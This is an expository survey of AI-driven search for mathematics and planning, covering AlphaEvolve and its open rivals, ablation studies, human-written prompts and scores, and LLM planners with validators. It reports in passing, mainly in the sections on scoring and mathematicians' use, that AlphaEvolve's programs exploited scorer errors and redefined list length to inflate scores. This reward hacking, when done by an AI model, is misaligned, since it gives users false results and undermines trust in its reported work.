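Stronger language models are still useful in geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a successor to AlphaGeometry whose language models are based on Google's Gemini and still only suggest the extra points. According to Duan and colleagues, the new system solves all 30 problems. It also has a faster engine, a richer geometric language and a better search, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

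HAGeo also relied on human knowledge. People had written the engine's rules and had to translate each problem into a language the engine could use. When Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate the problems, fewer than 20% of its translations passed a numerical check, and they corrected many of the others by hand. Random guessing was enough for many of these problems only after people had supplied the geometry and reduced the guess to a choice of a few points.

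## In AlphaEvolve and its successors, what do the model, the search loop and the human setup each contribute?

Random guesses often worked in olympiad geometry once people had built the engine and narrowed the choices. It is harder to tell how much each part contributed in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 as the successor to FunSearch, because the language model, the search and the ways for people to help all improved together. Other groups have since tried to separate these contributions, and their results suggest that the model and the human setup usually matter more than the design of the search loop, though one of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is an exception.

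### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch rewrote one Python function of at most 20 lines inside a fixed skeleton. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. A person writes the scoring function, supplies a starting program and marks the parts the system may change. In each round, the system picks a parent program and a few others from its database and shows them to the model with their scores. The model replies with edits to the parent, and the system runs, scores and stores the edited program.

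AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include instructions, equations or a research paper, whereas FunSearch's prompts contained little besides two earlier functions. AlphaEvolve also used stronger models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash producing many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro producing occasional better ones.

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this case, which dated from 1969. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to help design its AI chips, and outside firms had begun using it.

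FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls this improvement remarkable and unexpected and asks what caused it. If the samples were of the same kind, each of AlphaEvolve's proposals would be about a thousand times more likely to succeed, a gain of about ten bits.

But the two systems' samples differ in kind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, report on 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve. When they just wanted a good construction, they used what they call *search mode*, in which the model writes a program that *looks for* an object, whereas a FunSearch program builds one directly. The program starts from the best construction so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. One call to the model can therefore set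 off a search through millions of constructions. Ordinary code now does much of the guessing that the language model did before, and uses far less computation per guess. This probably explains part of the drop in samples, but the published experiments don't show how much.

The matrix result suggests what the model adds. The starting program used a standard gradient-based method to improve a guess. Over 15 rounds of changes, the model added random noise, a different optimiser, limits that loosen and tighten in cycles, and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. Most of these are familiar tricks in machine learning. The penalty is consistent with the prompt, in which the researchers asked for nearly whole numbers because their scoring function rounds them. So the model supplied the tricks, people supplied part of the aim, and the loop had to find a combination that worked.

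Novikov and colleagues argue that the handwritten rules older evolutionary systems used to edit programs are hard to design and can miss important features of a problem. They write that AlphaEvolve uses the model's "world knowledge" instead. FunSearch's random editor supports their point about handwritten rules, because its designers kept finding operations they had left out. This evidence comes from the older system because no published ablation of AlphaEvolve replaces the model with random edits.

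### What the published ablations show

Novikov and colleagues removed five parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time, on the matrix problem:

- *No evolution:* the model always sees the starting program, never an improved one.
- *No context:* the prompt leaves out information about the problem.
- *Small model only:* a single small model makes all the suggestions.
- *No full-file evolution:* the system may change only the loss function, the part of the program that measures error.
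- *No meta-prompting:* the model can't rewrite its own instructions during the search.

The tests without evolution and without context were repeated on the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve had raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

The AlphaEvolve paper concludes that every part of the system makes a significant difference. But it presents the results only as curves, each averaged over several targets and three runs. The curves plot a combined score against the fraction of a compute budget, and the chart doesn't give the size of that budget. The full system finished ahead, but it is hard to tell how much a gap on this scale matters, or whether the small model would have caught up given ten times the budget. That last comparison would help separate the contribution of the model's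 knowledge from that of search.

Two of these ablations also change the human setup. One removes the context that people gave the model, and the other allows the system to rewrite only the loss function.

### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token, using an autocorrelation problem. In terms of probability, two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on a fixed interval and added, and the goal is to choose that distribution so that the highest peak in the distribution of the sum is as low as possible.

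The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one to reach similar results. At those prices it was still the better buy, and many runs with the cheapest model beat the previous record for a few dollars in model fees. (Each call also triggers a timed run of the resulting program, so doubling the calls doubles that part of the computing.)

The ratio tended to be larger on harder problems, and on one of them the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. Repeated sampling with weak models had shown the same pattern.

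The expensive model alone sometimes did worse than a mixture of the expensive and cheaper models. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's ideas are usually worse but add variety. AlphaCode's random topic tags may have helped for a similar reason.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, using an open-source system they built along the lines of AlphaEvolve. One test problem is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, the system passed AlphaEvolve's published result after about 900 calls, which cost about $6. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it needed about 400 calls and $35. Again, the cheaper model needed roughly twice as many calls. Across the nine problems tested, Gemini gave the better result on five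 and Qwen on four.

The version with 32 circles shows how a comparison of models can fail to find any difference. Five models from three companies, including Qwen, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the same best sum of 2.93957, although one needed extra rounds. That sum is probably the best possible or very close to it. When several models can reach the best possible sum, a better model can only reach it sooner.

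### Simple loops against elaborate ones

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) kept the model family fixed and changed the search loop. They compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method.

The elaborate method is ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that resembles AlphaEvolve. The simplest, called random sampling, samples repeatedly from Gemini 2.5 Pro with no search loop. The third, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs and picks three at random from those that ran without errors, without favouring higher scores. It shows these three to the model with their scores when asking for the next 20, and starts again after ten rounds.

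Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five of them.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spreading 11 points in a triangle | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
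| Autocorrelation | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Two of the successes for each simple method were ties, on problems where all three methods reached the same value. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, because the runs were expensive. On average it ranked slightly above random sampling, so the results don't show that random sampling is better than evolution, only that a lot of extra machinery helped very little. The comparison seems fair, since one of the researchers works at Sakana AI, ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs, and the team tuned ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults did worse.

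"Random" is a little misleading here, since every sample came from one of the strongest models of 2025. The experiment shows how little the loop adds to a model that already proposes good programs. FunSearch fell far short of its best results without evolution, but its model was much weaker and its programs built an object directly. In these tests, each program could run for up to five minutes and do its own numerical search. The stronger model and the programs' own searches probably did much of what evolution did in FunSearch.

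On the kissing number problem, every $20 method fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, and even of the 592 that mathematicians had already found. Both simple methods stopped at 438, which is also the best known figure for spheres centred on the points of a regular lattice. They had probably found a textbook construction and not improved on it. Gideoni and colleagues say that the model usually writes the arrangement out directly and, at least in its first answer, doesn't extend known ones.

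AlphaEvolve's budget on this problem is unknown but was probably much larger, and its prompts probably contained more expert knowledge. Its score was also more helpful. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and measured how much the spheres overlapped, so the search could make progress by reducing the overlap a little at a time. If the score is just the number of spheres that fit, it doesn't improve until there is room for another sphere. We can't tell from this comparison which of these advantages mattered most.

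Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusion probably holds for much larger budgets. They cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. This gives their view some support, but the kissing number problem is a good reason not to extend it to every problem.

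The loop also mattered more when first drafts tended to fail. In ten machine-learning competitions, programs almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to let both simple methods use error messages to fix their code. Even then, random sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in only two of the ten, while sequential sampling did so in six. On ten optimisation tasks from programming contests, though, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight, with 50 programs each.

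### CodeEvolve's contrary results

Assumpção and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the search loop. Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, they ran their full system, a simpler evolutionary search, and a version that always gave the model the starting program three times each. The full system produced the best single result on every problem, though on two of them another version had a higher average. When packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. With 26, the simpler search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

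The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, random sampling also scored lower than ShinkaEvolve on the 26 circles, with 2.632 against 2.63598. A twofold reduction in evaluations is useful, but it is small next to the gains from better models, such as the 10,000-fold reduction in samples between AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2. A version can also "beat AlphaEvolve" by a tiny margin, as CodeEvolve did on the 32 circles, where its best result was 0.06% higher.

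They also partly agree about which part of a loop is useful. CodeEvolve can show the model a program's ancestors, or other programs from the database as inspiration. It still beat AlphaEvolve on the 32 circles when it used only inspiration, but not when it used only ancestors. The sequential sampling of Gideoni and colleagues does little more than show the model three other programs. Showing the model other programs may account for most of what a loop contributes on problems like these, with more intricate selection methods adding a little.

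The choice of model may explain the remaining difference, because a model that seldom writes a good program unaided has more to gain from seeing other attempts. ShinkaEvolve's results fit this explanation. On the 26-circle problem, it reached 2.63598 with Gemini 2.5 in one study, but only 2.61551 in the best of three runs with Qwen in the other. The studies also used different settings, so this evidence is only suggestive. A direct test would run the same ablations with a weak and a strong model under the same conditions.

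### What changes during a run

A final score doesn't show how a system reached it. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded every program from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs covered four evolutionary systems, five models and 16 tasks.

On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same branch had deleted earlier. Some of these may be routine lines that many versions need, but the share grew steadily during almost every run, which suggests that the models were returning to code they had already discarded.

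Pelleriti and colleagues also looked at 36 moments when a run had found a new best program. For each one, they gave the model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically scored 76% as much as the original. The researchers took this to suggest that the gains are broadly reproducible.

That seems generous. In some cases the new programs scored almost as well as the original. But for packing 26 circles, 76% of the best sum is about 2.0, and a plain grid of 25 equal circles already gives 2.5. On problems where records differ in the fourth digit, 76% of a record is a poor result. The replays also don't show how much the earlier programs in the prompt contributed. Measuring that would require the model's scores from the starting prompt.

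Pelleriti and colleagues also tested parameter tuning. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and had a language model pick out the constants, such as step sizes and numbers of repetitions, and suggest a range for each. They then adjusted the constants with a standard statistical method, using only 24 trials per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program with the best one from the whole run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13. In one run the evolutionary search had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

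The later rounds of these runs seem to have consisted largely of adjusting numbers in programs whose structure was already in place, and a language model is an inefficient tool for that. The loop was still useful, because it had produced the programs that the researchers tuned. The runs were also much shorter than AlphaEvolve's, which may use thousands of samples.

Changing constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Changing the program's overall structure had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising it. Bringing in an outside library had about 3.6 times the usual odds, though there were only 104 such edits and the automatic classifier was unreliable on this category. Changes like these draw on the model's knowledge of algorithms and software, which a numerical optimiser doesn't have.

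### What people tell the model

People contribute to these systems before the search begins, and even a small contribution can make a large difference. One problem Georgiev and colleagues studied concerns *Nikodym sets*, which are defined on a q × q grid of points with a special arithmetic in which lines wrap around. For every point of the grid, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through it. The goal is to make the set as small as possible.

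When q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve on its own found sets that left out roughly q log q of the q² points. The researchers then repeated the experiment, telling the system that about q^1.5 points could be left out, but not how. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the stated size. For q = 10,201 (101²), q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1.03 million.

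A hint like that contains no method, so the knowledge needed to build the better sets must have come from the model or from further search. Constructions of that size already existed in the literature, and the hint may have helped the model recall them. Similarly, in the SHA-256 test, models assigned almost no probability to the right function, even though their knowledge almost certainly included it.

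In other cases the model needed to see the method itself. A *difference basis* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some n. Its score is the set's size squared, divided by n, and lower is better. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 produce every difference from 1 to 6, so they score 16/6, or about 2.67. The record was 2.6571, and AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it without advice. After the researchers showed it code for Singer difference sets, a known family of sets, it reached 2.6390.

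AlphaEvolve didn't always need such help. In a problem about arranging thin triangles to cover as little area as possible, it beat a published construction for particular numbers of triangles within ten rounds, without any hints. But when it had to find a rule that works for any number, its programs did worse than the published construction until the researchers suggested starting from it.

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" when the user was an expert on the problem. They think it is best at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but nobody has had time to work out, and they doubt that it suits problems that need a deep new idea. These are impressions from extensive use of the system, and they did not run a controlled comparison of experts and novices.

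Gideoni and colleagues ran a small controlled test of hints. ShinkaEvolve comes with an expert prompt for packing 26 circles, which, among other things, suggests placing larger circles in the middle and names suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with this prompt, compared with one of three when the prompt only stated the task. With so few runs, a split this favourable to the hints would happen about one time in five even if they made no difference.

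The same expert prompt made both simple methods worse. Random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that their own system tends to make. Random sampling did match ShinkaEvolve's result, with 1,000 samples, when the prompt included a function that calculates the best radii for given centres. Two systems can therefore look very different in a published comparison because one had a prompt that suited it.

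### How people pose the problem

Changing a problem's formulation can matter more than any hint. The uncertainty inequality in the table above concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The problem is to find how close to zero both can permanently stop being negative. AlphaEvolve's version builds the function from four fixed curves whose weights must satisfy one condition, which leaves only three numbers to search for. Mathematicians had already reached 0.3523 with this formulation. AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods reached 0.3521, presumably because there was almost no improvement left to find.

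Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods reached the same result, 0.3482, on the same budget. Changing the formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as searching under the old one had.

They also tried the reverse, restricting the circles to a radius of 0.1. All three methods again reached the same sum, but it was 2.514, well below the usual 2.636, because the tighter restriction lowers the best possible score. On problems like these, people largely determine the result when they decide what the system may search through. The kissing number is different, because there the $20 methods never got close to the limit.

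The scoring function is also part of the human setup, and it can mislead the search. In their first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function. It always produced highly irregular functions that exploited errors in how the scorer approximated areas to get impossibly high scores. The researchers later found it safer to allow only functions made of steps of a fixed width.

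Noise in the score can also make a search choose the wrong design. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. The systems scored each design by running it three times on 30 questions. With so few questions, the winning designs were often just lucky, and their accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points on the next year's competition. All of them did worse than a simple vote among several of the small model's answers. When the researchers changed only the checking, by testing the most promising designs more thoroughly before choosing one, random sampling found a design that did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

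### How mathematicians use AlphaEvolve

When AlphaEvolve first appeared, Davis pointed out that its developers hadn't said how many hours people had spent on each result or how many different settings they had tried. Without that information, he argued, nobody could tell how powerful the system was "out of the box". Georgiev and colleagues later wrote that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, but that figure doesn't include the time spent looking at the results, changing the setup and trying again.

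Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe that cycle in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. They gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, then interviewed them and examined their records. The mathematicians started more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each, and published several papers on what they found. They usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. One typical user began with a series of short runs, changed the setup after each, and only later let an experiment run for days.

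Much of this work went into the score. One mathematician was looking for a small number of planes that together cut every edge of a shape, and the search had stalled because programs got no credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit, but the mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could keep moving while complete solutions still scored highest. Choosing such a penalty well requires understanding both the mathematics and how the search behaves.

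Users also spent a lot of effort closing loopholes. One program redefined the "length" of a list to get a higher score. Another user said that often, when AlphaEvolve seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating".

The study comes from Google DeepMind, and the participants could ask the development team for advice, so their experience may differ from an outsider's. Interviews also can't measure how much of a result came from the person and how much from the machine. But they do suggest that people usually keep revising the setup. Between runs, the mathematicians conducted a slower search of their own, varying the problem and the scoring function and judging the results themselves.

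Some of this knowledge is now built into the software. AlphaEvolve's developers spent months learning how to phrase problems. For the kissing number, for example, they found that asking for a time-limited search works better than asking for a finished arrangement. They put these lessons into the prompt of an assistant that helps new users set up experiments, and they gave another assistant a list of known ways to cheat the scorer. Mathematicians who rarely write code can now start with a short description of their problem, although the assistant's first setup is often wrong and they still have to correct it.

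## Do external critics make up for a language model's weakness at planning?

Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve spent much of their time writing and repairing a scoring function. Classical planning needs less of that work. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. VAL, a standard plan validator, reports which action fails and why. This makes it a ready-made sound critic, and researchers can attach it to both strong and weak models to see how much it makes up for their weakness at planning.

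### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati and colleagues say that language models do *approximate retrieval* instead of planning. The models produce plans that resemble those in their training data without working out whether the steps fit together.

Planning requires both knowing which actions are available and assembling them into a sequence that works. Language models know about many actions, so they can write a convincing wedding plan, which nobody will follow exactly. They do badly when one step can spoil the conditions another step needs.

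Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model can't be carrying out a search that takes longer on harder problems, because it takes about the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. That is a good argument about a model that answers immediately, but a model that first writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a harder problem. They reply that asking for written steps changes the original task, and that it hardly improved planning in their tests.

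Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati think language models are poor critics of their own plans. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), they had GPT-4 check its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems. This made the results worse in nearly every case, because GPT-4 rejected too many of its own correct answers. The results improved substantially when a sound external verifier checked the answers instead.

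Their framework, LLM-Modulo, therefore uses external critics to check correctness. It also keeps people out of the inner loop, because a person who repeatedly points out errors may end up doing the planning. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

### Seven wrong plans

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how the loop works. Four blocks are in one stack, which from top to bottom is yellow, red, orange and blue. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. A hand can move one block at a time, and only if that block has nothing on top of it.

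GPT-4's first plan began by lifting the red block. VAL rejected the plan and reported that the red block was not clear at step 1. GPT-4 used this feedback to correct the error in its next plan, first moving the yellow block out of the way. But later in that plan, it placed the orange block on top of the red one and then tried to pick up the red one.

The fourth plan spread the blocks out on the table, put red on yellow, and then tried to move yellow onto blue. It would have solved the problem if it had made those last two moves in the opposite order. VAL correctly reported that the yellow block was not clear, but its feedback did not include the fix. GPT-4 made the same mistake two rounds later.

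The seventh plan was the first without an illegal move, but it built the wrong stack, with yellow on red and red on orange. That was the goal of a worked example at the start of the prompt. The error looks very much like retrieval, although one transcript isn't enough to be sure. Most successful runs needed fewer rounds.

### Results with the plan validator

Valmeekam and colleagues chose 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed on its first attempt in each of three domains, and gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback on each problem. The domains were Blocks World, a delivery domain called Logistics, and Mystery Blocks World, which is Blocks World with the names disguised. The last column of the table shows the estimated total success rate, assuming the 50 problems in each domain were typical of GPT-4's failures there.

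| Domain | Solved on first attempt | Failures solved with VAL | Average rounds when successful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 34.3% | 41 of 50 | 3.7 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14.0% | 35 of 50 | 3.3 | 74% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4.3% | 5 of 50 | 7.0 | 14% |

Kambhampati and colleagues later wrote that performance in Blocks World "improves to 82%". This understates the result, because the 82% refers only to problems GPT-4 had failed. But the problems were small, with three to five blocks, and in a separate test 39 of 50 people solved one of them without help.

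The Logistics result is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on critics. GPT-4 rarely got a plan right the first time, but it could usually fix a wrong one within a few rounds of feedback, so its wrong plans must often have been close to correct ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues measured this closeness more directly with LPG, a conventional planner that repairs a flawed plan until it works. In Blocks World, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps starting from an empty plan and 8.9 starting from GPT-4's. Starting from a random plan of the same length took 20.1 steps, so the benefit came from the content of GPT-4's plans. Plans from an older model, Instruct-GPT3, reduced the search only to 14.5 steps.

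### Does detailed feedback help?

Stechly and colleagues gradually removed information from the feedback. With a sound verifier, the level of detail often made no difference. They also sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, without mentioning its earlier attempts, until an answer passed. This preserved most of the improvement, so the loop in those tests was doing little more than repeated sampling.

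Gundawar and colleagues found that more detailed feedback did help when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scheduled meetings around people's calendars. The model scored consistently lower when told only that a time didn't work than when given a list of every error. It did about as well with just the first error as with the full list.

The difference may come partly from how the models generated their answers. Gundawar and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model picked its most likely next token every time. Repeating the same prompt is almost useless at that setting, and telling the model only that its answer was wrong doesn't change the prompt much. The calendar errors were also easy to use, since learning that one person is busy at ten o'clock rules out every meeting at that time.

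Generating more candidates helped more than refining the feedback. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for several schedules at a time and followed up on each, it solved 87.4% of the calendar problems within ten rounds, compared with 61.6% for the basic loop. This improvement required more samples.

In a travel-planning task, deleting hotels from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%, but barely changed the weaker GPT-4o-mini's. Like DENDRAL's planning rules, the deletions used knowledge from the checking stage to narrow what the generator could propose.

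### Weak and strong models with the same critics

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, tested two older models on the same travel-planning task, which has 180 requests. With up to ten rounds of criticism, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from solving none of the requests to solving 9, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo went from 8 to 37. GPT-3.5 Turbo with critics therefore did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo alone, but GPT-4 Turbo with the same critics solved about four times as many requests.

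GPT-4 Turbo's unaided itineraries met 52% of the hard constraints, such as the budget, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's met 11%, so a critic had less to correct in GPT-4 Turbo's plans.

The later study of compound systems by Gundawar and colleagues covered this task and three other kinds of scheduling. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without critics and with up to ten rounds of criticism.

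| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Shared calendars | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

With critics, GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o working alone on all four tasks. But the larger models were well ahead again when they had the same critics. On three of the tasks, they also corrected a larger share of their failures with the critics' help. On the shared-calendar task, for example, GPT-4o-mini corrected 39% of its failures, while each larger model corrected about 60%. On the fourth task, scheduling meetings with friends, the larger models didn't clearly correct a larger share.

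A model's first-attempt score can be a poor guide to how well it will do in a loop. GPT-4o had the lowest starting score on that task, 3.4%, but gained by far the most, reaching 40.0%. It may have been repeatedly making one kind of mistake that feedback could correct.

The critics helped little on the hardest trips, which went through ten cities. With them, Claude solved 15 of 200 problems instead of 8, GPT-4o solved 6 instead of none, and GPT-4o-mini still solved none. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they say that completeness depends on the model.

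They suggest varying the prompt to draw out different kinds of candidates. That should help if the model can produce a good plan but seldom does. Choosing useful variations may also take knowledge of the task, which someone has to supply.

### Mystery Blocks World

Mystery Blocks World tests this limit by changing only the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". VAL works as before, and the problems are no harder for a conventional planner. The prompt still includes every rule, but the model can no longer draw on training text about stacking blocks.

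The critic that helped GPT-4 fix 41 of its 50 failures in Blocks World helped it fix only 5 of 50 here. GPT-4's plans also became almost useless to LPG, which needed 16.1 search steps when it started from them and 15.8 when it started from nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues say these results are to be expected.

The disguise may not have been entirely fair, because words like "attack" and "feast" have meanings of their own that could mislead a model. The English prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print also contains an error, in which a single action makes the same fact both true and false.

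Neither problem explains the drop, though. With random strings in place of the misleading words, GPT-4 solved 12 of 600 problems, compared with 26 for the misleading version and 206 for the original. When the researchers gave it the problems in a formal planning language instead of English, its score still fell from 106 to 3. GPT-4 evidently depended heavily on familiar words, and a sound critic could not make up for their absence.

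### Reasoning models

Later models proposed better plans. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocks World problems without a critic. It solved 52.8% of the problems on Mystery Blocks World, where no earlier model had reached 5%, and 37.3% with random names.

Kambhampati's group therefore revised its view and described o1 as an approximate reasoner instead of an approximate retriever. The group still considered o1 a fallible generator that needs external verifiers, and reported that adding them improved its results further.

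On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it labelled the problem unsolvable in only 27% of cases and usually produced a full plan anyway. It also took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem, while the conventional planner Fast Downward solved every one in about a tenth of a second.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test, which they later extended to models from 2026. They created 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools or feedback, and VAL only scored the answers. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

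| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, and nearly as many of the disguised ones. But the language models used vastly more computing power than Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

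Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocks World and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It never recognised the other four. If it had relied on remembered solutions, the disguise should have lowered its score more in the domains it didn't recognise. But by the published figures, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

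The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves no longer holds for the best models. In the disguised Blocks World, GPT-4 corrected only a tenth of its failed plans on tiny problems with 15 rounds of expert feedback, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 generally far larger problems in a single attempt. Using a better model therefore helped more than adding a perfect critic. A checker is still needed, because Gemini failed on about a third of the problems.

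Familiar words still help many models. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes when the names changed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms that describe the state of Blocks World a few at a time. Their language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused a problem, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that broke the rules. VAL can catch these mistakes, so a critic may still help such a model.

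### Writing a search heuristic once

Another approach is to let a conventional planner find the plan and have the language model write the planner's *heuristic*, a small program that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The planner explores the states with the lowest estimates first. It constructs only valid plans, so a bad heuristic usually wastes time but can't make a plan invalid.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked several models for 25 heuristics in each of eight domains. They tried each heuristic on a set of training problems and kept the one that solved the most. This is still generate-and-test, but the candidates are programs that guide a search, and the system can reuse the chosen heuristic on every new problem in the domain.

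For Blocks World, the winning heuristic from DeepSeek-R1 adds two for each block that is not where the goal requires and two more for every block above it. For the four-block stack that GPT-4 failed to solve seven times, red contributes four and yellow contributes two, so the estimate is six. The shortest plan takes ten actions. The estimate is too low because the heuristic leaves out the orange block, which is in the way. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate as long as it generally points the search in the right direction.

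The same planner, with different heuristics, solved these numbers of problems out of 720:

| Source of the heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small distilled version | 214 |
| Standard general-purpose heuristic | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 283 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 296 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 305 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |

All these runs used a slow planner written for teaching. With DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, it still solved more tasks than Fast Downward did with any of the traditional heuristics that Corrêa and colleagues tried, the best of which solved 324. Generating all 200 DeepSeek-R1 heuristics cost about $6.

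The quality of the language model mattered here as well, even though the planner did all the searching. Of the heuristics that the small version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote, 64.5% crashed on every training problem, compared with 8.5% for the full model. The small version's best heuristics did worse than the standard heuristic.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of problems when it wrote the plans itself and 52% when it wrote heuristics. The comparison is rough because the problems weren't identical, though they came from the same eight domains. The heuristics did much better in Blocks World, at 73% against 42%. Writing the plans directly worked better in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies, at 73% against 24%.

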